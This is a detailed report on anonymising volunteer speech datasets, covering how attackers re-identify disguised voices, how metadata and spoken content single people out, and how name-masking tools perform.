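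The noise shrinks to the size of a typical embedding only when ε reaches about 4,700, which is too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Much of the noise is also wasted because it changes the embedding's length as well as its direction, and speaker verification compares only direction.

#### Choosing a donor

The second method replaces the speaker's embedding with that of a donor, chosen at random from a public pool of 527 people. Donors who sound more like the speaker have a better chance of selection. Each donor's chance is proportional to

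exp(λ × similarity), where λ = ε/4

Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the donor and the speaker. At ε = 4, λ is 1. A donor with similarity 0.8 gets a weight of e^0.8, or 2.23, and one with 0.2 gets e^0.2, or 1.22, so the closer donor is only about 1.8 times as likely to be chosen. At ε = 40 it would be about 400 times as likely, and the choice would reveal much more about the speaker.

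Setting λ to ε/4 covers the worst case. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so swapping one speaker for another can change a donor's similarity by at most 2, and the donor's weight by a factor of at most e^(2λ). The total weight of all donors can change by up to the same factor in the opposite direction. A donor's chance of selection can therefore change by a factor of at most e^(4λ), which is e^ε.

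The collector can choose a donor once for each speaker or again for each clip. Choosing once uses the privacy budget once, however many clips the speaker made. If the collector chooses again for each clip, the budgets add up. At ε = 4 per clip, the 26 clips of an average English Common Voice speaker would use a total of 104. Choosing once therefore gives a better guarantee, but it requires a private table matching speakers to donors.

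#### How well it worked

Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested 109 speakers. With donor selection, the EER stayed near 50% up to about ε = 100. Above that, choosing a donor separately for each clip became less safe, and the EER fell to about 26% when the attacker had a recording of the same sentence. Choosing one donor per speaker kept the EER near 50% throughout. This is surprising at high ε, because an attacker who repeated the selection should often get the same donor or a similar one.

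Noise also left some speakers much more exposed than the average suggested. At about ε = 2,500, an attacker whose matching threshold wrongly accepted only 1% of strangers still correctly matched 20% to 30% of speakers. With donor selection, the same attacker correctly matched about 1%, no better than chance.

The word error rate on the altered speech stayed below 8%, and software that predicts how natural listeners will find a voice scored it about the same as the originals. Emotion recognition still worked with donor selection but got worse as the noise increased, because angry, happy and sad speech all shifted towards neutral.

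These tests did not include a semi-informed attacker, who would have trained on the altered speech. The guarantee covers that attacker too, but it is strong enough to matter only at low privacy budgets. Between about ε = 10 and ε = 100, a collector is relying on the tests rather than the guarantee. *DP-VOXLET*, another method with a formal guarantee, was tested against the semi-informed attacker from the 2024 challenge. Its highest EER was 41.2%, with a word error rate of 3.4%.

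Collectors may not need a privacy budget. If they choose donors entirely at random, the new voice reveals nothing about the speaker, and ε is zero. A larger budget makes the new voice more like the speaker's. In a pool of 100,000 voices made by blending donors, the average similarity between speaker and donor was 0.004 with random choice, 0.216 at ε = 10 and 0.665 at ε = 50. Tsaprazlis and colleagues did not test privacy with that larger pool, so they have not shown that a close resemblance is safe.

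#### What the guarantee leaves out

The privacy guarantee covers only the voice. The words stay the same, including any names, and people can also be recognised by their vocabulary and phrasing. This matters most when volunteers talk freely.

Donors get no protection either, because the system makes their real voices say things they never said. Tsaprazlis and colleagues suggest using synthetic voices where a donor's licence does not cover this. These are the better choice in every case, because having a licence does not mean having the donor's consent.

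A collector might give women only female donors and men only male ones to preserve the dataset's balance of male and female voices. The new voice would then reveal the speaker's sex with certainty, and the mathematical guarantee would no longer hold unless the collector also randomised that step.

### What altered speech is no longer good for

A low word error rate shows that a recogniser trained on ordinary speech can transcribe the altered clips, but dataset builders need to know whether one trained on altered clips can transcribe ordinary speech. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models for recognition, synthesis and emotion from scratch on altered speech, and argue that this is a more realistic test of how useful the altered speech is.

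Accent is the most obvious loss. If a Glaswegian and a Texan read the same sentence, their transcripts are identical, so a synthesiser given only the text produces both in the accent of the new voice. B5 may keep a little more of the accent because it works from sounds instead of spelling, but its new voices all come from English audiobooks. Clips altered this way could still be labelled "Scottish English" when they no longer sound Scottish. Someone who trained a recogniser on them to serve Scottish users would get little benefit and might not realise why.

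Dialect researchers would lose their evidence. They compare accents partly by measuring formants, which the McAdams method shifts by a different random amount in every clip. Resynthesis from text replaces the formants and the dialect's rhythm and melody.

Clinical speech has similar problems, though they depend on the illness. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on 14 diagnostic tasks in five languages. A method passed a task if the EER was at least 20% and the accuracy of diagnosis software fell by less than three percentage points. The best single method passed eight tasks. Two of the six tasks it failed also required removing private details from what people said, which none of the five methods attempts, so eight out of 12 is a fairer score.

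Changing the voice reduced diagnostic accuracy most for disorders of the voice itself. For conditions such as laryngitis, resynthesis from a transcript made diagnosis little better than guessing, because the synthesiser replaced the hoarse voice with a healthy one. Shifting the formants reduced accuracy less. Software for detecting depression or dementia was generally less affected, probably because it relies more on word choice and pauses. Resynthesis still made it less accurate when patients read a fixed text, because the words were the same for everyone and the synthesiser had erased the way each patient read them.

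Cui and colleagues built a system that adjusts its methods and settings for each task until the result passes, and it succeeded on all 14 tasks. This suits a hospital that knows which illness its partners want to study, but the collector of an open dataset can't know which features to preserve for uses nobody has thought of yet.

### Why volunteer datasets keep the real voices

Speech Commands, Common Voice and Kyutai's collection all publish volunteers' unaltered voices, and no volunteer dataset of comparable size appears to publish disguised voices instead. Researchers have altered Common Voice recordings for their own experiments, but this doesn't protect the speakers' privacy because their original clips are already public.

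Kyutai's project collects voices for a speech generator to imitate, so disguising them would defeat its purpose. Common Voice exists partly to capture accents and ways of speaking that other datasets lack, and the stronger disguise methods remove these.

Language is an even bigger obstacle. Common Voice covers 289 languages. T24 needs a good recogniser, a good synthesiser and a bank of emotional recordings in each language, and a community that had all of these would have much less need to collect speech. Results vary a lot even among widely spoken languages. One of the multilingual reference systems in the 2026 challenge had a word error rate of 17% in English and 44% in French.

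Changing the voices in a large dataset requires only modest computing power. Tsaprazlis and colleagues processed 16 clips in about seven seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, the roughly 2.6 million clips in English Common Voice would take about 13 days.

Disguising voices doesn't free the collector from privacy law if someone can still match the altered recordings to the speakers. A disguise that works today may also fail against future software.

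Some researchers would like to disguise voices at the moment of recording, so that the collector never holds the originals. *Listen to the Features* (2026) describes this as a long-term objective. Disguising voices this early would protect volunteers from leaks and from the collector's own staff, but nobody could go back to the originals later to correct a mistake or apply a better method.

For now, a collector can publish a disguised version openly and share the originals only with researchers who sign an agreement. Developers who only need clear speech in a major language can use the open version, while people who study accents or illness can apply for the originals. The collector must then keep the two versions separate. If one approved researcher leaks the originals, anyone can match them to the disguised recordings by file name or by the words spoken, and the disguise no longer protects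 the speakers.

Zheng and colleagues propose hiding a link to the speaker in the altered audio, so that an authorised person can trace a clip back to its source. They reduce the original speaker embedding to 192 bits and add these to the audio as an inaudible watermark, which they recovered exactly from about 99% of undamaged clips. But their decoder is publicly available, so anyone with named recordings to compare could use it to identify the speakers in an open dataset. The method is therefore suitable only if the collector can keep the decoder secret.

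## How changed voices hold up against attackers

The privacy score of a voice anonymisation system, its equal error rate (EER), depends on the attacker used to test it. The same altered recordings can seem almost perfectly private in one test and reveal the speaker in another. Researchers have built much better attackers since 2024, and the scores of the leading systems have fallen sharply.

### Three kinds of attacker

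Suppose someone has a podcast in which Maria speaks under her own name, and wants to find her among altered recordings. An ignorant attacker compares the podcast directly with the altered clips, using ordinary speaker verification software. A lazy-informed attacker first runs the podcast through the same anonymisation system, so that the podcast and the clips have the same kind of distortion. A semi-informed attacker does the same, but also runs thousands of other people's recordings through the system and trains the software on them to recognise speakers by whatever traces of their original voices remain.

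Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, tried all three attacks on the same audiobook recordings. This table gives some of their EERs, where 50% is guessing:

| System | Ignorant | Lazy-informed | Semi-informed, 2024 network | Semi-informed, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 47.4% | 45.7% | 27.3% | 17.5% |
| B4 | 47.8% | 49.5% | 30.3% | 14.5% |
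| B5 | 49.1% | 48.7% | 34.3% | 22.5% |
| T8-5 | 45.5% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 22.8% |
| T10-2 | 36.2% | 35.9% | 40.8% | 32.2% |

The first three columns of figures use the speaker recognition network from the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge. The last column uses WavLM, a larger model already trained on 94,000 hours of speech. B3, B4 and B5 are the challenge's reference systems, and T10-2 and T8-5 are entries from 2024. B4 and T10-2 rebuild the voice from the compact codes used in audio compression. For each clip, T8-5 randomly either converts the voice or generates a machine reading of the transcript.

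The WavLM attacker cut B5's EER by more than half, so a collector who tested B5 against only the first two attackers would wrongly conclude that it hides speakers almost perfectly. Miao and colleagues report similar results for the standard attacker in the 2026 challenge, which also uses WavLM, including an EER of 14.3% for B4.

### The first VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge

The organisers of the VoicePrivacy Challenge suspected that their own attacker was too weak. It used one fixed network that nobody had tuned for altered speech. In late 2024 they launched a contest for attackers instead of defenders. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) argues that a fair assessment needs the strongest possible attacker against every system, because real attackers can use any clue they find.

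*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Teams could attack seven systems: the five in the table and two more entries from 2024, T12-5 and T25-1. They received a description of each system, its code where available, and training recordings from 921 speakers in original and altered form. They then tried to match 1,496 altered clips from 40 speakers. Eleven teams submitted results.

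The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%. For six of the seven systems, the winning team took a network already trained to recognise ordinary voices and adapted it to the altered recordings. This technique is fairly standard, so a real attacker would not need to invent a new one.

In earlier tests, all four entries from 2024 had equal error rates (EERs) above 40%, the challenge's highest band for privacy. According to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), the best attackers pushed all seven systems down to the band that starts at 20% and changed their ranking. A collector who had chosen a system by its 2024 ranking might therefore have chosen the wrong one. Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that the earlier tests overestimated privacy, but that the best systems still give moderate protection, with EERs above 25%.

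B5 shows how quickly such estimates can become outdated. Although B5 itself did not change, its EER fell from 34% in the 2024 challenge to about 25% against the best attacker in the 2025 contest, and to 22.5% against the WavLM attacker later that year. Its EER in the 2026 challenge was 21.3%, but that figure isn't strictly comparable because the test now includes comparisons between men and women. If a collector had released a dataset altered with B5 in 2024, its speakers would have lost about a third of their measured protection within two years.

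### How a badly trained attacker flatters a system

Developers of anonymisation systems have little incentive to improve the attacker they test against, because a weak attacker makes the system look good. In *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation*, Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025) report that one published system's EER fell from 41% to 10% when they retrained the attacker. They calculate that the original test overestimated privacy by 74%.

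The fault was that the system chose new voices by applying a fixed formula to the speaker embedding, so all clips from one speaker got nearly the same new voice. If every training clip from Ben comes out sounding like Carl, the attacker's software can learn to label Carl's voice "Ben" without learning anything about Ben that survives the change. That shortcut is useless on the test recordings, which have other speakers and other new voices. Panariello and colleagues removed it by giving each training clip a random new voice. The software then had to learn the traces of the original speakers, and it became far more accurate.

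Small differences between the attacker's copy of a system and the real one can also distort the result. When Panariello and colleagues trained the attacker on a version of B5 with a different component for extracting speech sounds, the EER rose from 34% to 44%. Replacing only the last stage of B3, which turns the measurements back into sound, made almost no difference.

They also propose a check that any collector can run: set aside a tenth of the attacker's altered training recordings, then measure the EER on both those and the real test. If the attacker does unusually well on the held-out recordings but badly on the test, it has probably learned a shortcut. The check caught every case of overestimation in their paper. It can't show that a properly trained attacker is the strongest available, so it complements a search for better attackers.

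### What survives when the voice changes

Most anonymisation systems mainly replace timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different even when they sing the same note at the same volume. People also differ in rhythm, melody, accent and speaking style, and many systems keep some of these traits in the new voice.

Bakari and colleagues trained attackers to concentrate on these other cues. They converted more than a million interview clips to voices chosen at random from 99 people, but kept the original speakers' labels. Timbre then carried almost no information about who was speaking, so the software had to learn from the rest. On ordinary recordings, the resulting WavLM attacker had an EER of 7.8%, much worse than the 0.4% of a version that could use timbre, but good enough to identify many people. On B4's altered speech, in a lazy-informed attack, it reduced the EER from 44.5% to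 32%.

Bakari and colleagues acknowledge that some timbre may have survived the conversion, so they can't attribute the whole improvement to rhythm and style. Their special training also stopped helping once both versions of the software had trained on the altered speech under test. This makes sense, because training on altered speech also forces software to rely on whatever the anonymiser leaves behind.

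The result for T10-2 is more worrying. A related attacker, trained on converted audiobooks and never on T10-2's own output, reached an EER of 14.4%. The semi-informed WavLM attacker, which trained on that output, did worse, at 32.2%. Bakari and colleagues suggest that T10-2 is especially good at hiding rhythm and style, but this is hard to reconcile with the 14.4%. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* points to a likelier explanation. It reports that T10-2's developers did not alter the training recordings as the rules required, and warns that this may weaken the attacker. The same paper had praised T10-2 for the best balance of privacy and usefulness among the most private systems.

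Two studies looked at a single cue each:

- **Timing.** Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, built attackers that use how long a speaker holds each sound, taking the neighbouring sounds into account.
- **Accent.** *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) found that accent survives in altered speech and helps to identify speakers. It also found that systems protect speakers of some accents less well than others.

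Protection can also differ between men and women, and which group is less protected depends on the system. In the 2024 challenge, one entry had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, while another had 24% for women and 37% for men. A collector who looks only at the average could release a dataset that exposes one group much more than the other.

### A test on 4,949 Common Voice speakers

The VoicePrivacy tests use a few dozen people who read audiobooks. The per-speaker test by Dufour and colleagues is more relevant to open datasets, because it used Common Voice volunteers. It tested two anonymisation systems (B3 and B5) against three semi-informed attackers, with one, three or five clips per speaker, for a total of 18 combinations.

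With one clip, most speakers had a linkability close to zero. With five, most had a linkability of one, meaning the attacker picked the right person every time, even from the full pool of 22,024. B5 protected speakers better than B3 did, and WavLM was again the strongest attacker, but in every combination many speakers had a linkability at or near zero or one.

The attackers had the advantage of about 11 named recordings of each person on average. These recordings also came from Common Voice, so a shared microphone may have helped the attackers too. However, they had trained only on audiobooks, and someone who trained on altered Common Voice recordings might do better.

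Dufour and colleagues also asked whether the same people were always at risk. For each of the 18 combinations, they listed the speakers who were easiest to link, roughly the top quarter, and those who were hardest to link:

| | In all 18 lists | In at least one list |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to link | 5 speakers | 4,300 speakers (86.9%) |
| Hard to link | 166 speakers | 4,574 speakers (92.4%) |

The 86.9% is less alarming than it sounds, because picking a quarter of the speakers at random 18 times would include about 99% of them at least once. Hardly anyone would be on all 18 lists by chance, so the 166 people who were always hard to link probably have something in common. But the lists changed a lot. Of the people on either of two "easy" lists, 39% were on both when only the attacker changed, and around 30% were on both when only the anonymisation system or the number of clips changed.

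Collectors therefore can't make a dataset safe by running one attack, removing the speakers it identifies and publishing the rest. They also can't reliably tell a volunteer beforehand whether their voice is easy or hard to recognise.

### Why speaker codes undo much of the protection

Five clips per speaker is very few for an open dataset. The average speaker in English Common Voice has about 26. If Mozilla altered every clip with B5 but kept the speaker codes, an attacker could combine five or more clips from nearly anyone who had recorded for a few minutes.

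Spontaneous speech gives a similar result. Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, used telephone conversations between strangers, with 1,753 speakers in the test. They gave each clip a new voice and let the attacker combine 5, 10 or 15 clips on each side of the comparison:

| Attack | 5 clips | 10 clips | 15 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
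| Lazy-informed, averaging one embedding per clip | 43.8% | 40.3% | 37.6% |
| Semi-informed, averaging one embedding per clip | 18.7% | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Semi-informed, one embedding from all clips together | 15.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Words only, without training on altered speech | 39.6% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| Unaltered speech, one embedding from all clips together | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The third attack joins the detailed measurements from all the clips before reducing them to an embedding, which keeps small clues that summarising each clip separately would lose. With 15 clips, its EER was only about five points higher than on unaltered speech.

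The attacker that read only the transcripts did better than the lazy-informed attacker that listened to the voices. Garg and colleagues also tested an attacker that used both voice and words but was not trained on altered speech, and it got 22.6% with 15 clips. They did not report results for a semi-informed attacker that used both, which might do better still. In a dataset of assigned sentences, the words would help an attacker little, but the traces in the voice would still accumulate from clip to clip.

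### When an attacker can be nearly certain

An average error rate also does not show how often an attacker can be confident of a match. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) measured how many true matches an attacker finds while wrongly accepting very few other speakers. They altered real speech with B5 and gave the attacker up to 200 known recordings of each target.

Two attackers had the same fine-tuned network but combined the known recordings differently. One averaged their embeddings. The other compared the altered clip with each known recording and kept the highest score:

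| Known recordings | Method | EER | True matches at 0.1% false matches | True matches at 0.01% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Average | 36.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 | Highest score | 35.1% | 19.3% | 18.8% |
| 200 | Average | 36.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 200 | Highest score | 20.8% | 58.7% | 52.8% |

With 30 recordings, the two attackers' equal error rates differ by about one point. At the strictest setting, however, the second attacker found about a hundred times as many true matches as the first, because averaging dilutes a strong match with weaker ones.

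Suppose an attacker with 200 recordings of a podcaster searched for a match among altered clips, one from each of the 99,724 speakers in English Common Voice. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, the search would return about 100 wrong speakers and, if the podcaster had taken part, would have a 59% chance of including the podcaster. At 0.01%, it would return about 10 wrong speakers, but that estimate is unreliable because the test had about 50,000 pairs of different speakers, so the threshold is based on about five false matches.

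Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tried to recover speakers' sex and accent from the altered speech. Comparing embeddings directly worked no better than guessing, but a basic classifier trained on the same embeddings identified both sex and accent (North American, British or South Asian) almost perfectly in their less controlled test.

This may overstate the leak. The researchers chose replacement voices "of desired speaker attributes", so the classifier may partly have recognised the new voice's sex and accent. But collectors who match the new voice to the speaker's sex would create the same leak. The researchers leave the interpretation of some of these results to future work.

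### Is changing the voice still worthwhile?

The best argument for anonymisation is that it defeats easy attacks. Someone who downloads a standard speaker recogniser and compares a podcast with clips altered by the anonymisation systems B3, B4 or B5 does little better than guessing. To do better, the attacker needs to know roughly how the system works, alter recordings and train a network, and a nosy colleague is unlikely to go to that trouble.

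However, only one person has to do the work, because others can adapt the code and trained models that Garg and colleagues have published. Keeping the anonymisation method secret doesn't reliably help either, since the attacker that brought T10-2 down to 14.4% had never trained on its output.

Large search pools also protect speakers, provided that each speaker contributes little. In an earlier test, software matched a single unaltered Common Voice clip to the right person among 10,000 about a third of the time. With one altered clip, Dufour and colleagues could hardly ever link most speakers, even though their results include pools as small as 21 people. This substantial reduction in risk had largely disappeared by the time they had five clips from a speaker.

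The third argument is that some systems come close to perfect privacy. The 2024 entry that combined Whisper with a speech synthesiser reached an EER of 49.5%. The later attacker contest left out that entry but included T8-5, which uses the same method for some of its clips. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 reference system that also gives the synthesiser only text and a new voice. Miao and colleagues report EERs of 46% to 47% for it in French, Spanish and German, but only 22.7% in English.

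The gap may exist because the attacker was trained on thousands of hours of converted English speech before being adapted to each language. If so, speakers of the other languages may be less protected than the results suggest. Some of the English result could also come from the attacker recognising speakers by their words, because audiobook readers tend to read different books. Volunteers who read randomly assigned sentences could not be identified that way, so resynthesis could protect them better than the 22.7% result indicates. Nobody has yet tested this on a volunteer dataset with attackers this strong.

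The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found that attackers performed near chance against some systems. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) used telephone recordings of 223 people to test five systems that change voices in real time. The best had EERs between 47% and 51%. Against the weakest, the attacker's top 50 candidates included the right speaker 45% of the time, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the speaker labels. The first candidate was right 12% of the time, about 25 times as often as with shuffled labels.

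All the attackers in that test were ordinary recognisers with no training on altered speech. The poor results are therefore solid evidence of a leak, but the good ones are weak evidence of privacy, because B5 also looked nearly perfect against such attackers. With the two best systems, the right speaker was in the top 50 only about 11% of the time, well below the rate for shuffled labels. This suggests that the altered sound misled the recognisers, and retraining them might correct the problem.

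Changing voices is therefore worth the effort for a large dataset of assigned sentences if the collector resynthesises the speech from the text, picks a random new voice for each clip and publishes no speaker codes. It helps much less where users need to know which clips come from the same speaker, or where people talk freely at length. In either case, the collector should not promise anonymity and should warn volunteers that someone may one day recognise them.

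## Removing identifying details from metadata, words and background sound

Disguising a voice does little to hide a speaker's identity if the dataset lists their age and village, or if they mention their employer while talking. Collectors can remove many such details more easily than they can disguise a voice. However, developers need some of these details to check whether their software works for everyone.

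### How ordinary details single people out

In Common Voice's free speech collection, people answer questions in their own words. *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (Mozilla Common Voice, 2026) lists what comes with each English clip: a speaker code, the clip's length, the question, sometimes a transcript, and the speaker's age band and gender if they gave them. In *SpS. Questions and Problems in English Dataset*, a forum user who downloaded the files reported two more columns, for accent and language variant, that the datasheet doesn't list.

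Gender, age group and district don't identify anyone on their own, but a combination of them can. Suppose 400 people make recordings in a small language, and half of them are women. Of the 400, 40% are under 30, 25% are in their thirties, 15% in their forties, 12% in their fifties and 8% are 60 or over. The speakers are spread across eight districts, with 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5% in each.

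If these details are unrelated, the expected number of women aged 60 or over from one of the smallest districts is 400 × 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.8. A group with an expected size of *m* has exactly one member with a probability of about *m* × e^(−*m*), which is 36% here. Adding up this probability over all the groups gives the number of speakers likely to be alone in theirs:

| Details released | Possible groups | Speakers expected to be alone |
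|---|---|---|
| Age band and sex | 10 | 0 |
| Age band, sex and district | 80 | 12 |
| The same, plus phone or laptop (half each) | 160 | 38 |
| Sex, district and two age bands (under 40, 40 or over) | 32 | Fewer than 1 |

An outsider would still have to find out which older woman from that district took part. A neighbour may already know.

Many real datasets are smaller than this. The first English release of Common Voice's free speech had only 148 speakers, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 1.0*. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a plan to record ten speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages. If those ten had the mix of ages in the example, about three would be the only speaker of their sex in their age band. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) used interviews with five older Cantonese speakers in New Zealand, some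 of them prominent in their community. One speaker chose to have the recordings released only after their death, an option few collectors offer.

Timestamps are easy to overlook as identifying details. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a collection that stored session times and asked for no direct identifiers. This is a sensible way to manage a collection, but if a collector publishes exact times, anyone who remembers when a colleague recorded can find that colleague's clips. Publishing only the year is enough for most users.

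### An experiment with invented locations

In *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing a speaker's location helps an attacker identify a disguised voice. They knew of no public dataset that pairs speech with detailed locations, and collecting real locations would have exposed the speakers. So they assigned invented locations to the 22,024 speakers in an older English version of Common Voice.

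Thiombiano and colleagues used the 2021 UK census to assign the speakers to census areas in Rutland, a small English county. They matched each area's share of the population and, roughly, its mix of ages and sexes. They then grouped speakers in the same area into invented households of one, two, or three or more people.

They disguised every clip with B1, a reference system from the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge that alters the speaker embedding and resynthesises the speech. Their semi-informed attacker had trained on audiobooks disguised in the same way. For each target, the attack had three steps:

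1. Discard every candidate whose location differs from the target's.
2. Set the matching threshold so that, on average, one of the remaining candidates passes.
3. Compare the target's voice with each remaining candidate, and count a success if exactly one passes.

As in other tests of singling out, the candidate who passes need not be the target.

Luck alone still succeeds about 37% of the time in a large pool, but its chance rises as the location shrinks the pool, and reaches 100% when only one candidate is left. Thiombiano and colleagues call this chance the conditional reference, because it depends on how many candidates the location leaves. Subtracting it from the success rate shows what the voice contributed. These are the results for 12,800 candidates with one clip each:

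| What the attacker uses | Candidates left, on average | Success rate | Luck alone | Voice's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 12,800 | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.012 |
| Voice and neighbourhood | 540 | 0.493 | 0.368 | 0.125 |
| Voice and smallest census area | 123 | 0.585 | 0.370 | 0.215 |
| The same, for targets living alone | 24 | 0.718 | 0.378 | 0.340 |

Narrowing the pool to 24 people helped identify speakers because B1 had left a trace of the original voice that was too faint to pick one person out of 12,800 but often strong enough to pick one out of 24. The smaller pool alone barely raised the success rate of random guessing. A collector who tested only the voice would have seen a result close to chance and might have considered the release safe.

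The ignorant attacker gained less. Its success rate rose from 0.343, slightly worse than chance, to 0.395, slightly better than chance, for targets living alone. The risk rose even when the attacker knew the locations of only 10% of speakers, mostly for those speakers. Location mattered less when the attacker had more speech. With 3,200 candidates, the semi-informed attacker's success rate from the voice alone rose from 0.42 with one clip to 0.95 with 30.

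Because the locations were invented, these figures are a limited guide to real datasets. Thiombiano and colleagues assigned them without regard to how people sounded, whereas a real accent often hints at where someone lives. They also placed volunteers from many places in one county. England and Wales have nearly 189,000 of the smallest census areas. If 12,800 speakers were spread evenly over them, more than nine in ten would be alone in theirs, and an attacker who knew the area could identify them without using the voice. However, the main results assume that the attacker knows every candidate's exact location, which Common Voice doesn't publish. The results are mainly a reason for collectors to be cautious about adding postcodes.

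### What developers lose when details disappear

Mozilla Foundation collects labels to find missing groups, and the labels reveal gaps. In an older English version of the dataset, 45% of clips were labelled male, only 15% were labelled female, and 37% had no label (Mozilla Common Voice, 2022). Researchers also want the labels for testing software. In *Identity disambiguation in common voice*, Lin, Sterns and colleagues (2026) prepared the dataset for fairness tests across demographic groups.

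A collector has four main ways to limit the risk:

| Choice | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collect | Ask nothing about the speaker | Nobody can easily check whether the software fails women or older people |
| Coarsen | Publish two age bands instead of five | In the 400-speaker example, the 32 people aged 60 or over disappear among 140 aged 40 or over |
| Release separately | Publish totals for each detail, with no link to clips | Users can see who is missing but can't measure errors for each group |
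| Restrict access | Give full labels only to approved researchers | Other people can't repeat the tests, and someone must review requests |

Coarsening metadata also rules out some uses. In *Age meta data*, forum user Akeith asked Mozilla for exact ages to develop software that estimates age from a voice, but Common Voice provides only age bands.

The rarest groups are the easiest to single out and the most likely to need separate checks. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation added "Intersex", "Transgender" and "Non-binary" to its options for sex or gender. It had kept the older list partly for safety, because gender-diverse people face discrimination or violence in many places where it collects speech. That danger remains when a public file labels a voice "Transgender" and a relative could recognise the speaker. Speakers should be able to provide such a label for use only in statistics.

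A collector could keep the detailed labels private, test developers' software on request and publish the error rate for each group. This would require staff and computing power, but developers would learn how often their software fails for each group without learning which speakers belong to it.

### What people reveal when they talk freely

Short assigned sentences reveal almost nothing about the volunteer, but longer texts are riskier if each person reads something different. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) removed the original voices completely by having a synthesiser read transcripts of audiobooks. An attacker still reached an equal error rate (EER) of 34.8%, where 50% is chance, because the readers had chosen different books. The easiest reader to identify, with an EER of 7.9%, was reading *The Theory of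 the Leisure Class*, published in 1899. For conversations, the EER was 45.9%.

Free speech is also more revealing because speakers may talk about themselves. In the English clips from Common Voice, people mention their children, their studies and their home countries, and some of these clips are also labelled with the speaker's age band and gender. The questions encourage this, including one about the speaker's beliefs about God. The GDPR gives religious beliefs the same special protection as health data. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) reports that the Puno Quechua project in Peru prepared sentences and questions on subjects including healthcare, and released more than 35 hours of free speech. A question about how people in the area treat a cold is safer than one about the speaker's own health.

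Mozilla Foundation assures donors that it removes personal information before adding audio to the open database. It may remove account details, but it leaves in personal information that people say in the recordings. Names would also be hard to find because 69% of the English clips have no transcript to search. *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (2024) found similar neglect of privacy in datasets of spontaneous speech for health research.

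Collectors can tell speakers what to leave out. *Omnilingual ASR* gave participants a list of personal details to avoid. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) warned participants that they would be excluded without payment if they mentioned their full name, address or workplace. That penalty gives people a reason to hide a slip, so a button for deleting the last answer would work better.

### Word choice as a signature

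People can also be recognised by their vocabulary and habits of speech, even if they never mention a personal fact. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, gave language models pairs of podcast transcripts and asked how likely it was that both came from the same speaker. When the transcripts came from different episodes, the two best models had equal error rates of 25% to 29%. This may be partly because speakers return to favourite subjects, but the rates were still 32% to 35% when both transcripts came from a single episode.

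Shortening the unknown speaker's transcript from about 200 words to 50 raised the EERs to between 33% and 35%. A single answer in Common Voice is even shorter, averaging about ten seconds. But the speaker codes group each person's answers, and the average English speaker contributed nearly two minutes, or perhaps 250 words.

Software can also disguise word choice. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite transcripts of phone calls before a synthesiser read them aloud. This reduced an attacker's ability to match speakers by their words to about chance, although the attacker had not trained on rewritten text. The rewriting also lost some of the meaning, with the best model scoring about 0.7 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The rewritten speech no longer shows how people talk, which defeats the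 purpose of collecting spontaneous speech.

### Finding and masking names

Masking names changes much less of the recording. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset for emergency medical services, describes the usual procedure:

1. A speech recogniser writes a transcript with the time of each word.
2. An entity tagger, a program that looks for names of people and places, marks the words to hide.
3. Another program replaces those words in the transcript and puts a beep or silence over them in the audio.

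The second step often goes wrong. Cui and colleagues compared an entity tagger with a language model on two sets of Chinese recordings. They scored both with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of sensitive passages found with the share of marked passages that are actually sensitive. On calls to a crisis hotline, the tagger scored 0.57 and the language model 0.86. On speech exercises that began with names and ages, the tagger scored 0.34 and the language model 0.91. The language model did well partly because the researchers' system adapted its instructions to each dataset, for example by telling it to look for name-like words at the start.

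Results are worse on more varied material. *REDACT* (2026) tested software on synthetic texts in 25 languages, and the best system had an F1 of only 0.64. Some tools also hide too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that 65% of the messages redacted by a widely used tool contained needless redactions, and that the tool had also missed 159 names.

A small error rate can still expose someone who says a name repeatedly. If software catches each mention 86% of the time, independently, it has only a 22% chance of catching all ten mentions in an interview. A second check helps, as with the system described in *RedactOR* (2025), which searches the audio again after checking the transcript and muted several passages that the first check had missed.

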